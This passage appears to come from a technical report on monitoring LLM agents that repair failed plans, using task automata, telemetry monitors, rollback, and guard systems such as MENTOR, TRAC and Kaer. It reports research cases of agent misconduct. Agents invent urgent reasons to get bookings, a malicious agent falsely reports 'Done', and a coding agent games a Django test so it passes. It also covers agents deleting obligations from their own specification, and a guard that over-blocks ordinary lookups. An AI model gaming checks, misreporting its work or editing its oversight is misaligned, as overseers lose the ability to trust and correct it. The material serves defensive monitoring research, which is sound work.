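Some endless retries are visible in the agent's source code. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 endless loops with a scan that turns each project into a graph of model calls, tool calls and the paths that lead back to them. The scan then checks whether an effective limit covers each circular path. Retries without a limit were the largest group, with 17 of the 68. One project's program asked a language model for a plan until it could parse the answer. It discarded the parsing errors and had no limit on attempts, so a model that kept making the same formatting mistake would have kept the program running indefinitely.

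Many of the loops had an exit, but in 26 cases it depended on the model's own output, such as a reply with no further tool calls. A limit can also be in the wrong place. If an inner agent may take at most ten turns but an outer loop keeps restarting it, the total number of turns is still unlimited. For the same reason, the monitor has to keep the count for a stall budget itself, where neither the agent nor its retry logic can reset it.

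Language models were less reliable at finding these loops. On the 264 projects where the scanner's first stage had found candidates, a coding agent that used the same model as the scanner found 50 of the 68. It raised 140 alerts and hit a time limit or an error in 75 projects. Hou and colleagues also reviewed the alerts that only the language models had raised and confirmed seven more loops that the scanner had missed.

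### Sidetracked repairs

Work outside the tracked events doesn't change the automaton's state. If the agent responds to the crash by writing a general copying framework for 120 hours, the automaton stays in "backed up", as it would during an endless retry. The time limit for that state will raise an alarm, but the overseer can't tell from the alarm which of the two has happened.

A sidetrack that reaches its milestones on time is harder to catch. Suppose the agent rewrites the company's nightly backup scripts while the export runs in the background, then redesigns the reporting tool during the comparison. Both steps finish on schedule, so the distance to completion falls as it should and no time limit expires. But the company has paid for a lot of unapproved work and now has new, unreviewed backup scripts.

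A monitor can detect a sidetracked repair better by counting steps and money spent than by counting hours, if it compares the figures with past runs. The share of steps without an advance is nearly useless. A healthy run that reaches four milestones in 60 steps makes no advance in 93% of them, and a badly sidetracked run that takes 600 steps to reach the same four makes none in 99%. The difference is clearer in steps per milestone, which rise from 15 to 150. Cost per milestone works the same way. The monitor should compare both measures stage by stage, because an agent normally does very little while a long copy runs.

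These figures show that something is absorbing effort, but they don't identify it. For that, the monitor can ask of each step which remaining obligation it serves. The automaton supplies the list. In the "backed up" state, the agent still owes a finished copy, a verification and a switch:

| Step | Remaining obligation it serves |
|---|---|
| Export the orders table to a file | the copy, through the load that follows |
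| Install a library that the export needs | the copy, through the export |
| Rewrite the nightly backup script | none, since the backup is already confirmed |
| Write a general copying framework | the copy, at a cost of 120 hours |

The last row shows the weakness of this test. A resourceful agent can connate almost any step to some obligation, so the overseer also has to consider the time and resources the step takes. If a step helps with the copy but takes five times as long as the whole export, the overseer should review it even though it is relevant.

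*AgentTether* (2026) describes one way to judge relevance. Its system converts the agent's current intent and next action into numerical representations of their meaning and measures how far apart they are. It tolerates less distance for destructive actions than for actions that only gather information, and a language model confirms the high-risk cases. The comparison takes little compute, but it can miss a sidetrack that is described in much the same words as the task, such as building a copying framework when the task is to copy a database. The comparison should also use the approved task, because if the agent's current intent has already become "improve our backup scripts", every step of the sidetrack will match it.

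*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) warns against relying entirely on a language model to judge a run, since its verdict on the same run can vary and a second unpredictable model adds to the instability of the first. Its system builds a structured representation of a programming agent's run and uses fixed algorithms to check for signs of drift before the agent's next action. The system uses a language model only to give advice after those algorithms find such signs.

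Language models can learn to judge better when an agent needs intervention. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, define goal drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal, often through steps that each look reasonable. In one example, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs for the next part of a question, but the agent then runs three more searches on the same film. In another, a checking agent keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough. The researchers used a second model to watch the agent and decide when to intervene. Without special training, this model raised scores on seven question-answering benchmarks by 1.84 points on average. After training on the outcomes of its own interventions, it raised them by 6.66 points with fewer than one intervention per task.

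### Goal drift after a temporary subgoal

Every repair is a temporary subgoal. The agent debugs the copying tool to finish the copy, and it must stop debugging once it finds another route. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language models can drop a subgoal like this. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio, one quarter per step. The instructions set a lasting goal of minimizing the portfolio's carbon emissions, but told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The two goals favor different stocks, so the researchers could use the agent's trades, rather than its stated aims, to measure how far it drifted from the assigned goal.

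The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the researchers then observed ten more quarters. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of those it already held.

That failure to sell was the more common kind of drift throughout. Agents often went back to buying low-emission stocks but kept the high-emission ones from the profit phase, despite instructions to sell them. Similarly, an agent repairing its plan might return to the task but leave export files on a shared disk or the nightly jobs switched off. An automaton detects this only if its specification requires the cleanup, as with the rule that the agent must delete any exported files before it finishes.

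To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of equal length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the record alone does not explain it. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text, drift increased with the number of random replies. This suggests that models imitate the pattern of behaviour in the record. The researchers treat the result as suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

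Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents the goal of maximizing profit and sent them news and stakeholder messages that favoured the environment. Over 30 quarters, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal.

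In a harder test, GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal and another ten in which it should have switched back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten quarters of taking over. Most other models recognized the right goal and invested new money to match it, but again kept the old stocks. The effect of an inherited record differed in a simulated emergency room, so its size seems to depend heavily on the setting. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

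A common response to a stall is to hand the job to a more capable model along with the full log. The result suggests that if the log contains 200 steps of work on a copying framework, the new model may continue the framework. A simple precaution, though neither experiment tested it, is to give the new model the approved task, the automaton's current state, the remaining obligations and a short list of what has already failed, instead of the full log.

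### Automata learned from past runs

Some monitors learn an automaton from records of earlier runs, which saves the work of writing a specification. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built such automata from twelve public collections of agent runs. Their program reduces each step to an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and creates one state for each activity plus a start state. The agent is in the state of its latest activity, and the automaton has a transition wherever one activity followed another in the records, apart from most of those seen only once. The automata had between 7 and 43 states and took a fraction of a second to build.

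An automaton of this kind describes what agents usually do next. It has no record of milestones, because everything before the latest activity is forgotten. An agent that has just run the copying tool is in the same state whether or not a backup exists. Every state is also accepting, so the automaton contains no notion of a finished task. The two sorts of automaton therefore react to different things:

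| Run | Learned automaton | Task automaton |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reruns the copying tool and waits, over and over | familiar moves, unusual only in their number | no advance, so a limit expires |
| The agent exports the records with a program nobody has used before | unusual | advances when the copy finishes |
| The agent switches without verifying, as careless past runs did | familiar | enters the trap |

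Unusual behaviour can still be a useful warning. Cho and colleagues found that whether a run fitted the automaton did not predict its success. But they could predict failure by training a classifier on features such as how often a run visited each state and how surprising its transitions were. They measured the classifier's performance by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, where guessing would score 50%. The best result was 94% for customer service in telecoms and 80% for SWE-agent, the program that fixes software bugs. Training the classifier required past runs with known outcomes.

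The researchers also built a simple alarm for runs in progress that flags agents cycling among a small number of states. On SWE-agent, it fired after 32% of the run on average and reached an F1 score of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of these runs failed. The published precision and recall imply that the alarm also flagged about 84% of the runs that went on to succeed. The AUROC at about the same stage, a fairer measure, was 66%. Fixing a bug normally involves cycling through searching, editing and testing, so it is hard to distinguish productive cycles from idle ones using an automaton that doesn't represent what the agent still has to achieve.

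A learned automaton is therefore best used in addition to the task automaton. It can flag unusual behaviour between milestones, where the task automaton gives no signal, but a good repair may require an unusual step.

### Telemetry monitors

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) monitors an agent with a small network instead of either kind of automaton. The monitor reads measurements from each step, including a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its own words, the type of action, and any errors. The network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's measurements. The monitor adds up the prediction errors over time, so many small errors can trigger an alarm as well as one large one. It sets the alarm threshold so that about 5% of healthy runs would exceed it. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds and doesn't require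 calling a language model.

Dubey inserted failures into real agent runs and measured how many the monitor caught. The rates varied widely among nine sets of runs:

| Inserted failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| A chain of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of the five sets that had it |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

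Loops are thus the easiest case to detect. Monitors of this type can detect sudden goal drift, but none detected slow drift, because each step differs only slightly from the one before. Repairs usually turn into sidetracks in this gradual way. The monitor also needs time to detect a failure. In another project's collection of failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor caught fewer than 5% of the failures when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

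When the monitor was trained on one language model and used on another, with the same tasks and tools, it did no better than guessing and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Retraining it on the new model's runs raised the AUROC to 88.5%. A repair creates a milder version of the same problem because it often introduces tools and commands that no healthy run used.

Simple checks against the task did better than the telemetry monitor. One of Dubey's checks recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the results the agent received. Another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires, which is close to checking for unmet obligations. The first caught 60% of failed runs, and the two together caught 96%, with no false alarms among 63 successful runs. The monitor caught 54% of the same failures and flagged 17% of the successes. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in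 these runs, but on 120 later runs the two still caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The tasks were short and used simulated tools. The checks also look at a finished answer, so they would not have interrupted an agent that was still retrying.

### Rolling back a flagged run

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers 95 failed runs. The problem was detected in about a third of them, but none of those detections led to a response that removed the faulty state. These figures are approximate because they come from AI-assisted annotation, but they suggest that agents often continue from a faulty state even after the error is detected.

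Rolling back means returning the run to an earlier point and continuing from there. Dubey tried this on 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer and that the checks had flagged. Each one went back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and the agent tried again with different amounts of help:

| What the agent received | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only another attempt | 16% |
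| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The finding of the failed check, with figures | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without figures | 45% |

Only the last result was clearly better than a plain second attempt after correcting for testing several options. With it, the success rate over all 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%. The checks had flagged no correct runs, so none were spoiled.

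These were mostly mistakes of arithmetic or omission. Dubey also ran 25 live tests with inserted failures. Retrying fixed only one kind of failure, an abrupt change of goal, in four of five cases. When a tool was broken, going back produced the same broken result. For loops, the benefit was that the agent stopped after ten steps instead of 30. An endless rerun of the copying tool belongs in this group. Rolling back to just before the first crash leads to another crash unless the agent also learns that the tool will not work.

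*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a method for long-running agents that is designed to pass on that knowledge. A language model first picks a range of saved checkpoints that precede the decision behind the failure. A second step excludes checkpoints known to lead to dead ends and chooses one from the rest of the range, taking into account how often the agent has already returned to each. The agent keeps its notes on what went wrong, so it does not have to discover the broken tool again.

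When the agent rolls back to a checkpoint, the monitor has to restore the automaton's state too. If the agent restores the new database to its empty state, the event c is no longer true, but the automaton will still be in "copied" unless the monitor saved the automaton's state with the checkpoint and restores both together. The monitor should not restore the stall budget, because an agent that returned to the same checkpoint every evening would then start each morning with a full budget while the records stayed in the old database.

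## Responding to an alarm

When a monitor finds a problem, its response can range from reminding the agent of its remaining work to stopping the agent until the overseer answers. Responding too mildly to a serious problem lets the agent do damage, but stopping the agent over a false alarm delays good work. The right response depends on the automaton's verdict and the quality of the evidence behind it.

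### Five responses

The table lists the responses from the least to the most disruptive:

| Response | What the monitor does | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Remind | lists the open obligations | the verdict is "currently violated", as it is for all unfinished work |
| Suggest | names a step that would advance the automaton | the agent has gone longer than usual without an advance, or the monitor has just refused a step |
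| Block | refuses a step | the step would lead to the trap state, or would end the session with an obligation open |
| Force a new plan | makes the agent replace its remaining steps | one step keeps failing, or the time limit for the current state has run out |
| Pause | stops the agent until the overseer answers | the agent can no longer complete the task as approved, or has used its whole budget |

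The monitor can send reminders and suggestions on weak evidence because they do little harm to a run that is going well. Many stall alarms are false, so pausing for the overseer each time would waste a lot of the overseer's time.

Blocking relies on correct labels. If the labeller misses a real backup, the automaton stays in its start state and the monitor blocks every attempt to copy the records. After blocking the same step two or three times, the monitor should recheck the evidence for earlier events before blocking it again.

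### How MENTOR advises an agent

MENTOR, Anand and colleagues' system for checking tool calls against written procedures, uses the first three responses. They prepare it once for each manual, starting with a translation loop in which Claude Opus 5 plays three roles. A translator writes the rules as formulas. An evaluator writes test runs based on the manual and labels each as compliant or not. Ordinary code compares these labels with the formulas' results and returns disagreements to the translator, which can revise a formula or contest a label by citing the manual. An orchestrator settles the remaining disputes. The loop ends when the formulas and labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds.

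Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove that the formulas are right. All three roles could misread a rule in the same way, and no person judges the test runs. For an approved task, the overseer could judge the disputed runs in place of the orchestrator.

A program then turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. At each position, the agent chooses a tool call and the environment chooses the result. The program marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it advances an open obligation. The agent may make any call that is not unsafe, even if it is not progressing.

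In the paper's main example, a traveller needs to get from Toronto to Chicago, and the manual forbids flights under 500 km. At the start, booking a train, booking a flight and ending the session count as unsafe, while checking the distance counts as progressing. When the distance turns out to be 700 km, booking a flight then counts as progressing. Ending the session stays unsafe until a booking succeeds.

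If the records task is in the "backed up" state, the same method would mark a traffic switch as unsafe and a copying command as progress. But a crash does not change that state, so the method would keep suggesting the broken copying tool. The monitor also needs a limit on failed attempts.

During a run, a language model acts as the labeller. Before the first call, it turns the request into structured data, in this case a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago with no urgent reason given. It later assigns each free-text tool result one label from a fixed list, or none. A solver checks the details of each proposed call, such as the ticket class, and can find values that the manual permits.

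One of the two ways Anand and colleagues deliver the advice is a prompt shield, which adds text to the tool's reply. For example, if the agent tries to book before checking the distance, the shield blocks the call, quotes the violated rule and gives the exact call to make first. If an allowed call leaves obligations open, the shield lists them and suggests a call that would advance one of them.

The token shield acts while the language model is still writing the call. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among possible tokens according to their probabilities. The shield sets a token's probability to zero if it can only lead to unsafe tools. If a token leads towards a progressing call, the shield adds 0.5 × b to its probability, where b starts at 1 and grows with each step in which the agent does not make that call. The shield then rescales all the probabilities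 to sum to 1.

For example, suppose the right token has a probability of 2% and the shield doesn't adjust the others. The first boost raises it to 0.52 / 1.5, or about 35%. If the agent makes another call and b rises to 2, the next boost gives 1.02 / 2, or 51%. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers used it only with open models.

### When blocking causes a stall

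Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other systems that block calls and described how those systems failed. In one task, a traveller asks for business class on a 90-minute flight, but the manual requires economy unless there is an urgent business need. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without telling the agent what to do instead. In five runs, the agent never booked a flight.

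DynaGuard uses a language model as its judge and gives an explanation for each refusal. The judge's input includes the calls that went through but not those it blocked, so it often repeats the same explanation. In one airline task, an agent running on Gemma 4 had to book an economy flight using details from an earlier reservation. DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because the agent had not asked the user for confirmation, although the manual requires confirmation only for certain actions, such as changes to the booking database. The agent kept repeating the same three lookups, even after the surrounding program prompted it to finish, and reached its limit without booking anything.

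An explanation can also encourage an agent to cheat. Without a shield, the booking tool rejects business class and replies that the traveller needs an urgent reason. Agents often invented one. MENTOR blocks the first request and suggests the same flight in economy, so the agent never receives that reply. In the one run where the agent made up an urgent reason anyway, MENTOR blocked the call because the traveller had not given one.

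A refusal should come with a step the agent is allowed to take. Dubey's rollback tests support this, since agents recovered most often when they learned which check had failed. But weak agents may ignore even exact advice. In a simulated clinic, Llama 3.1 had to check the food inventory before feeding a patient. The prompt shield blocked the feeding and named the missing check, but the agent made other calls and tried to feed the patient again without ever checking the inventory. With the token shield, it checked the inventory and then treated the patient.

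### How much the advice helped

The main measure in these tests is Pass^5, the chance that all five runs of a task succeed. It is demanding: an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs has a Pass^5 of 0.9⁵, or 59%. Anand and colleagues used 191 tasks in four fields from MANTRA, a benchmark they had built earlier, and 90 banking and healthcare tasks from AgentOrca. They left SOP-Bench out of the main results because its evaluator ignored the details of tool calls. The table gives the average Pass^5 over the fields in each benchmark:

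| Agent | MANTRA: no shield | Prompt shield | Token shield | AgentOrca: no shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12–13% | 21% | 42% | 0% | 81% | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30–31% | 56% | 48% | 30% | 86% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 31–39% | 62% | 49% | 24% | 81% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 47–52% | 60% | 49% | 85% | 91% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42% | 60% | – | – | – | – |
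| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 59% | – | – | – | – |

The prompt shield raised every agent's average. With it, the small open model Gemma 4 did better on MANTRA than either commercial model did without a shield. The token shield was better than the prompt shield only for Llama 3.1 on MANTRA.

Some unshielded scores are ranges because the paper reports two sets of results, which can differ widely in a single field. For Qwen3 on the Operations tasks, one set gives 45% and the other 28%. A ten-point gain in one field may therefore be due to chance.

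The comparison with AgentSpec is the best evidence that advice helps more than blocking alone, because the same translation loop wrote the rules for both systems. With Llama 3.1 as the agent, an average of 28% of single runs on MANTRA succeeded without a shield, 33% with AgentSpec and 55% with MENTOR's prompt shield. With Qwen3.6, the figures were 62%, 65% and 68%. A stronger agent seems better able to work out what to do after a refusal without advice. The two systems also label events differently, so advice may not account for the whole gap between them.

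Anand and colleagues also varied the models that wrote the rules and labelled the events. They measured Pass^3, which requires three successful runs. With Qwen3 as the agent on the Operations tasks, Pass^3 was 64% with rules written by Claude Opus 5 and 34% with rules written by Claude Sonnet. On retail tasks, Sonnet's rules worked about as well as Opus's.

The labeller mattered even more on the clinic tasks, where Qwen3 scored 80% with GPT-4.1 as the labeller but only 2% to 7% with ordinary open models. Without a shield, Qwen3 had succeeded in all five runs on at least 33% of these tasks, so a shield with a poor labeller was much worse than none. Training a small open model on GPT-4.1's labels brought its results close to those of GPT-4.1. Using GPT-4.1 as the labeller cost at most 1.2 US cents per task.

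MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an agent from giving a customer false information in a message. Anand and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for tasks that involve talking with people.

### Letting the agent finish with work undone

In the MANTRA tests, MENTOR stops refusing the agent's attempts to finish after 25 tool calls, even if obligations remain open. This limit prevents a session from continuing indefinitely when the agent cannot complete its task or the monitor is wrong, but it also allows a session to end before the required work is done. With the token shield, Llama 3.1 made 27.9 calls per airline task on average, which suggests that many runs reached the limit.

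If the company applied the same rule to the records task, the agent could rerun the copying tool 25 times, announce that it has finished and end the session with the records still in the old database. The monitor would still have enforced the ordering rules, but it would no longer guarantee F s, the obligation to switch traffic. The monitor should record such a session as "stopped with obligations open" and notify the overseer. Pausing the agent at the limit would be safer still, because only the overseer could then accept unfinished work.

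### Intervening before a violation

An extended version of TRAC tries to act before the agent reaches the step that would break a rule. Alamdari and colleagues have the model generate several possible continuations, label their events and run them through the formulas. The share of continuations that break a rule within three steps serves as the estimated risk. If it exceeds a threshold, TRAC uses one of three interventions:

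- Resampling: the model generates five possible outputs, and TRAC keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Prompting: TRAC adds what remains of the threatened formula to the prompt, in plain English, and tells the model to double-check its action.
- Substitution: a second copy of the model chooses the action, with instructions that contain the rules but not the task.

Alamdari and colleagues tested these methods on delivery, cooking and science tasks, with 40 runs for each method. At least one intervention reduced the violation rate for every combination of model and setting, though by varying amounts. Task performance, measured by packages delivered or progress through the task, did not fall significantly. The researchers chose models that could follow the instructions but still broke rules fairly often, so the interventions would help a more reliable agent less.

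These interventions suit ordering rules such as "never switch before verification". They would not stop an agent from endlessly rerunning a broken tool, because TRAC never counts an unmet "eventually" as a violation while the run could still continue. The sampled continuations also contain no new replies from the environment, so they cannot show that the next copy will crash. Substitution has a further weakness for an approved task, because a model that is not given the task can choose a harmless action that gets the agent no closer to finishing.

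### When to force a new plan

In *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026), an agent replans after repeatedly failing to meet one condition in its plan. Before acting, the agent writes the plan as a list of conditions, such as "the water has been heated to a boil". It takes an action aimed at the next condition, and a validator checks whether the condition now holds. If it does not, the agent tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it writes new conditions for the rest of the plan.

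That threshold was 30 in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory that rejects many commands because of their wording, and three in the other four benchmarks. The agent could replan only two or five times, depending on the benchmark. The records task needs a low threshold because the copying tool is unlikely to succeed after crashing twice. The monitor could reasonably force a new plan after the second crash. Tewari's theory can then help choose between a small repair and a complete replacement.

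The method scored 59.2 in ScienceWorld, compared with 47.9 for the best earlier method that needed no training. Jeong and colleagues estimate that it would have scored 27.5 without replanning, based on adjusting the scores of recorded runs rather than rerunning the agents. Replanning was less useful in a travel benchmark, where success fell steadily as the number of replans rose. A new plan cannot help when none of the available flights or hotels meets the traveller's requirements.

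The agent writes the conditions in this system, so it can change them when it gets stuck. This is acceptable for conditions that describe the steps of a plan, but the overseer's milestones have to stay as approved. On some web research tasks, the system also accepts a finding after two rejections if the finding has any substantive content. Jeong and colleagues reason that partial data is better than endless retries. In the records task, a similar rule would emit "copy verified" after two failed comparisons.

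Another rule is to count identical tool calls, warn the agent when they repeat, and pause for a person if it continues. OpenDev, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, has one component that detects repeated calls and another that can hold an action until the developer approves it, which could be combined to do this. The developer can choose manual, semi-automatic or automatic approval, and can make a permission persist. Persistent permissions reduce interruptions, but they can outlast the situation that justified them. For example, permission to load files into an empty test database should not cover the same command once customers are using that database.

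### Repairs that need new permissions

A new plan may require access that the overseer never granted. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, address this in a system where a central planner assigns subtasks to several agents. The user first chooses the capabilities that the task may use, such as reading files or running code. If a subtask fails, the planner can change only unfinished work, using seven operations:

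- run a subtask again
- rewrite its instructions
- change its capabilities
- give it to another agent
- add a subtask
- remove one
- change which results a subtask receives

If a repair needs a capability outside the original set, Kaer prompts the user for permission, which applies only to that subtask and that agent. If the user refuses, Kaer rejects the repair and stops the planner from proposing it again for the same failure. The task ends without a result once the agents have failed a fixed number of times.

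Kaer also guards against an agent that lies to get the plan changed. A failed agent cannot explain itself to the planner in its own words, but has to pick from a fixed list of reasons, such as "information not found". Mallick and colleagues tested this with 14 tasks that required replanning and 14 aims for a malicious agent, such as deleting data. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, the results were:

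| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3% | 92.3% |
| Kaer with free-text explanations | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| ControlValve, which sets the permitted agents and rules in advance | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| Magentic-One, with no defence | 91.4% | 35.0% |

The fixed list made Kaer much safer but left out useful details, such as where an agent had found the missing data. With a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kaer completed more tasks with the fixed list than with free text, so the list does not consistently reduce task completion.

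In the most successful attack on Kaer in these tests, the malicious agent did no work and reported "Done". This succeeded in 34% of trials because Kaer replans only after a reported failure. In the records task, a task automaton with independently checked events would catch this because it would stay in the "backed up" state until a check confirmed the copy.

Permission checks and the automaton catch different mistakes. Removing a subtask requires no new capability, so Kaer could accept a repair that drops the verification, but the automaton would reject it. The automaton would accept an export that sends the files through an unapproved outside service, unless a separate rule forbade it. A repaired plan therefore needs to pass both checks.

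### When the overseer must approve again

A repair that switches tools does not need new approval if it stays within the agent's permissions and budget and still reaches the accepting state. Asking anyway gives people more plans to review, and people who receive many plans tend to skim them, as the practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues did. Apart from requests for more access or a larger budget, the agent should return to the overseer in three situations.

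An alarm can mean that the accepting state has become unreachable. The automaton may be in the trap state, or its remaining path may depend on something that can no longer happen. Failure to find a repair is weaker evidence of this because the planner may have missed a method. In that case, the monitor should report "no repair found" rather than "impossible".

An alarm can also mean that an assumption behind the approval has failed. ContrAgent's IDLE verdict marks this case but does not specify what the agent should do next. If the old database becomes unreadable, the agent might wait, restore the backup or give up, and these choices affect customers very differently.

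The third is that the automaton must change. The specification may rule out a good way to do the job, such as using a snapshot from the hosting company that would serve as well as a backup. It may also leave out something the overseer now wants, such as encryption that the legal department now requires.

If the overseer agrees to a change, the writer should revise the formula, replay the trace through the new automaton and show the overseer a run that only the new version accepts. For example, if the overseer agrees to skip verification because the comparison script is broken, the new formula would accept b, c, s even if the script later worked. The overseer may therefore want to limit the exception to this run or require verification the next day.

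The agent needs a safe way to wait for an answer. Before the switch, it can usually leave customers on the old database and let a background copy finish. If traffic has already moved to an unverified copy, waiting may do more harm than moving it back. The original approval should therefore specify whether the agent may do so without asking.

### Why the agent must not edit the automaton

An agent that can edit its own specification can make any task count as finished by deleting the remaining obligations. In the records task, it would only have to remove F s. An agent could do this without bad intentions if, while trying to fix a failed plan, it treated an unmet obligation as one more error to correct.

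An outsider could also influence the edit. Mallick and colleagues consider a system that rewrites its policy after each failure, using whatever the agents have reported. They conclude that an attacker could change the policy with one malicious report, and the policy would no longer guarantee anything. The same risk applies to an automaton if the agent reads emails, web pages or customer records that contain hidden instructions.

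The agent should be able to propose a change in words, but only the overseer should be able to approve it. This restriction must cover everything that determines the verdict, including the event definitions, the labeller's code, the stored trace and the stall budgets. If the agent can redefine "copy verified", it can reach the accepting state without changing the formula.

### What to tell the overseer

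A list of states and formulas is of little use to most overseers. The report should begin with the decision they have to make and then give the evidence for it. Suppose the old database fails after the backup, and the agent proposes to restore the backup and check the new copy against it. The report could contain:

| Part of the report | Records task |
|---|---|
| Decision | May the agent restore this morning's backup and check the copy against it instead of the original? |
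| Reason for stopping | The old database has not responded since 14:10, and the approval assumed that it would stay readable. |
| Progress | The backup is finished. The copy, the verification and the switch remain. |
| Evidence | A separate job confirmed the backup at 09:40. Two checks from different machines cannot reach the old database. |
| Failed attempts | The copying tool crashed twice, and an export stopped when the database failed. |
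| Options | Restoring, checking and switching would take about 16.5 hours and lose all changes after 09:40. Repairing the old database might save them but could take longer. |
| While waiting | The agent changes nothing. Customers cannot reach their records. |

TRAC can supply much of the evidence automatically. Whenever a step changes the remaining formula, it saves the step number, the agent's input and output, the events and the new formula. Alamdari and colleagues call this record a witness. In the records task, it would contain one entry for each completed milestone and omit the hundreds of steps in between. Crashes do not change the formula, so they would be missing too, and the monitor has to add failed attempts from the log.

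The report should keep the agent's own account separate from facts the monitor has checked. An agent may wrongly conclude that the old database is beyond repair, or repeat a false claim from a file. If the overseer can see that the claim comes only from the agent, they can ask an engineer to check the database before giving up a day's changes.

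## When the automaton accepts what the overseer did not want

An automaton can accept a run that the overseer would have refused, even if the formula matches the approval exactly and every label is true. AI researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when a system satisfies its stated objective without doing what its designers intended. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour in *AI Finds A Way*, some real discoveries and others exploits. They conclude that machine learning often delivers "what you asked for but not what you wanted", and that modern language models can make the problem worse.

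In the records task, most such failures produce the trace b, c, v, s, which is also the trace of a perfect run. No formula over these four events can distinguish those failures from a perfect run, so catching them requires a new event, a stricter definition of an existing one, or a check outside the automaton.

### Progress that goes out of date

One failure, discussed earlier with the translation of the approval, does leave a different trace: b, c, v, c, s. The agent verifies the records and then copies them again, and the original formula still accepts the switch to the unverified copy.

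The longer formula prevents this with its added part, N = G (c → (¬s W v)). At a step without c, N carries over unchanged. At a step with c, N carries over and ¬s W v joins what remains of the formula. In q3, only F s and N remain, so a copy brings back ¬s W v and returns the automaton to q2. After the switch only N is left, and a copy made then leaves (¬s W v) ∧ N, a remainder that the original automaton never produced. If the monitor keeps running after the switch, the automaton has seven states:

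| State | What remains of the formula | b | c | v | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | all five parts | q1 | trap | trap | trap |
| q1 (backed up) | (¬v W c) ∧ (¬s W v) ∧ F s ∧ N | q1 | q2 | trap | trap |
| q2 (copied) | (¬s W v) ∧ F s ∧ N | q2 | q2 | q3 | trap |
| q3 (verified) | F s ∧ N | q3 | q2 | q3 | q4 |
| q4 (done) | N | q4 | q5 | q4 | q4 |
| q5 (copied after the switch) | (¬s W v) ∧ N | q5 | q5 | q4 | trap |
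| trap | false | trap | trap | trap | trap |

The distance to completion now shows the lost progress. For an agent that verifies both copies before it switches, the distances are:

| Formula | Start | b | c | v | c | v | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| With N | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the new automaton, q4 and q5 are both accepting, because a weak until doesn't require its second condition to occur before the trace ends. An agent could therefore copy old records over the live database after the switch and stop there, and the automaton would still accept the task as done. Replacing W with U inside N fixes this, because a verification must then follow q5, so q5 is no longer an accepting state.

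The repair adds about six hours for each new comparison. The company can avoid this delay by making the old database read-only before the last copy, but that interrupts service.

Other milestones can also go out of date. The automaton stays in "backed up" even if someone later deletes the backup. A rule of the same form, G (d → (¬s W b)), where d means someone deletes the backup, would require a new backup before the switch. Each such rule can double the number of live states, because the automaton has to track whether the milestone still holds.

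### Events that happen for the wrong reason

Suppose the comparison script finds 4,000 mismatched records. The agent edits the script to skip the date columns, runs it again and gets an empty list. If the writer defined v as "the comparison script lists no mismatches", the label is true and the automaton moves to "verified". The only sign of a problem is the edit to the script between c and v, and that edit may be legitimate if the two databases store dates in different formats.

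Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced a real case of an event with the wrong cause. The task was to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, in which the command to flush output (send waiting text on at once) had no effect. The official test writes some text, calls the flush command, writes more text and checks that a flush happened at some point. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-30B left the flush command broken and made every write flush instead, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before calling the command, the repair failed. The repair also introduced an error for output objects that can write but not flush.

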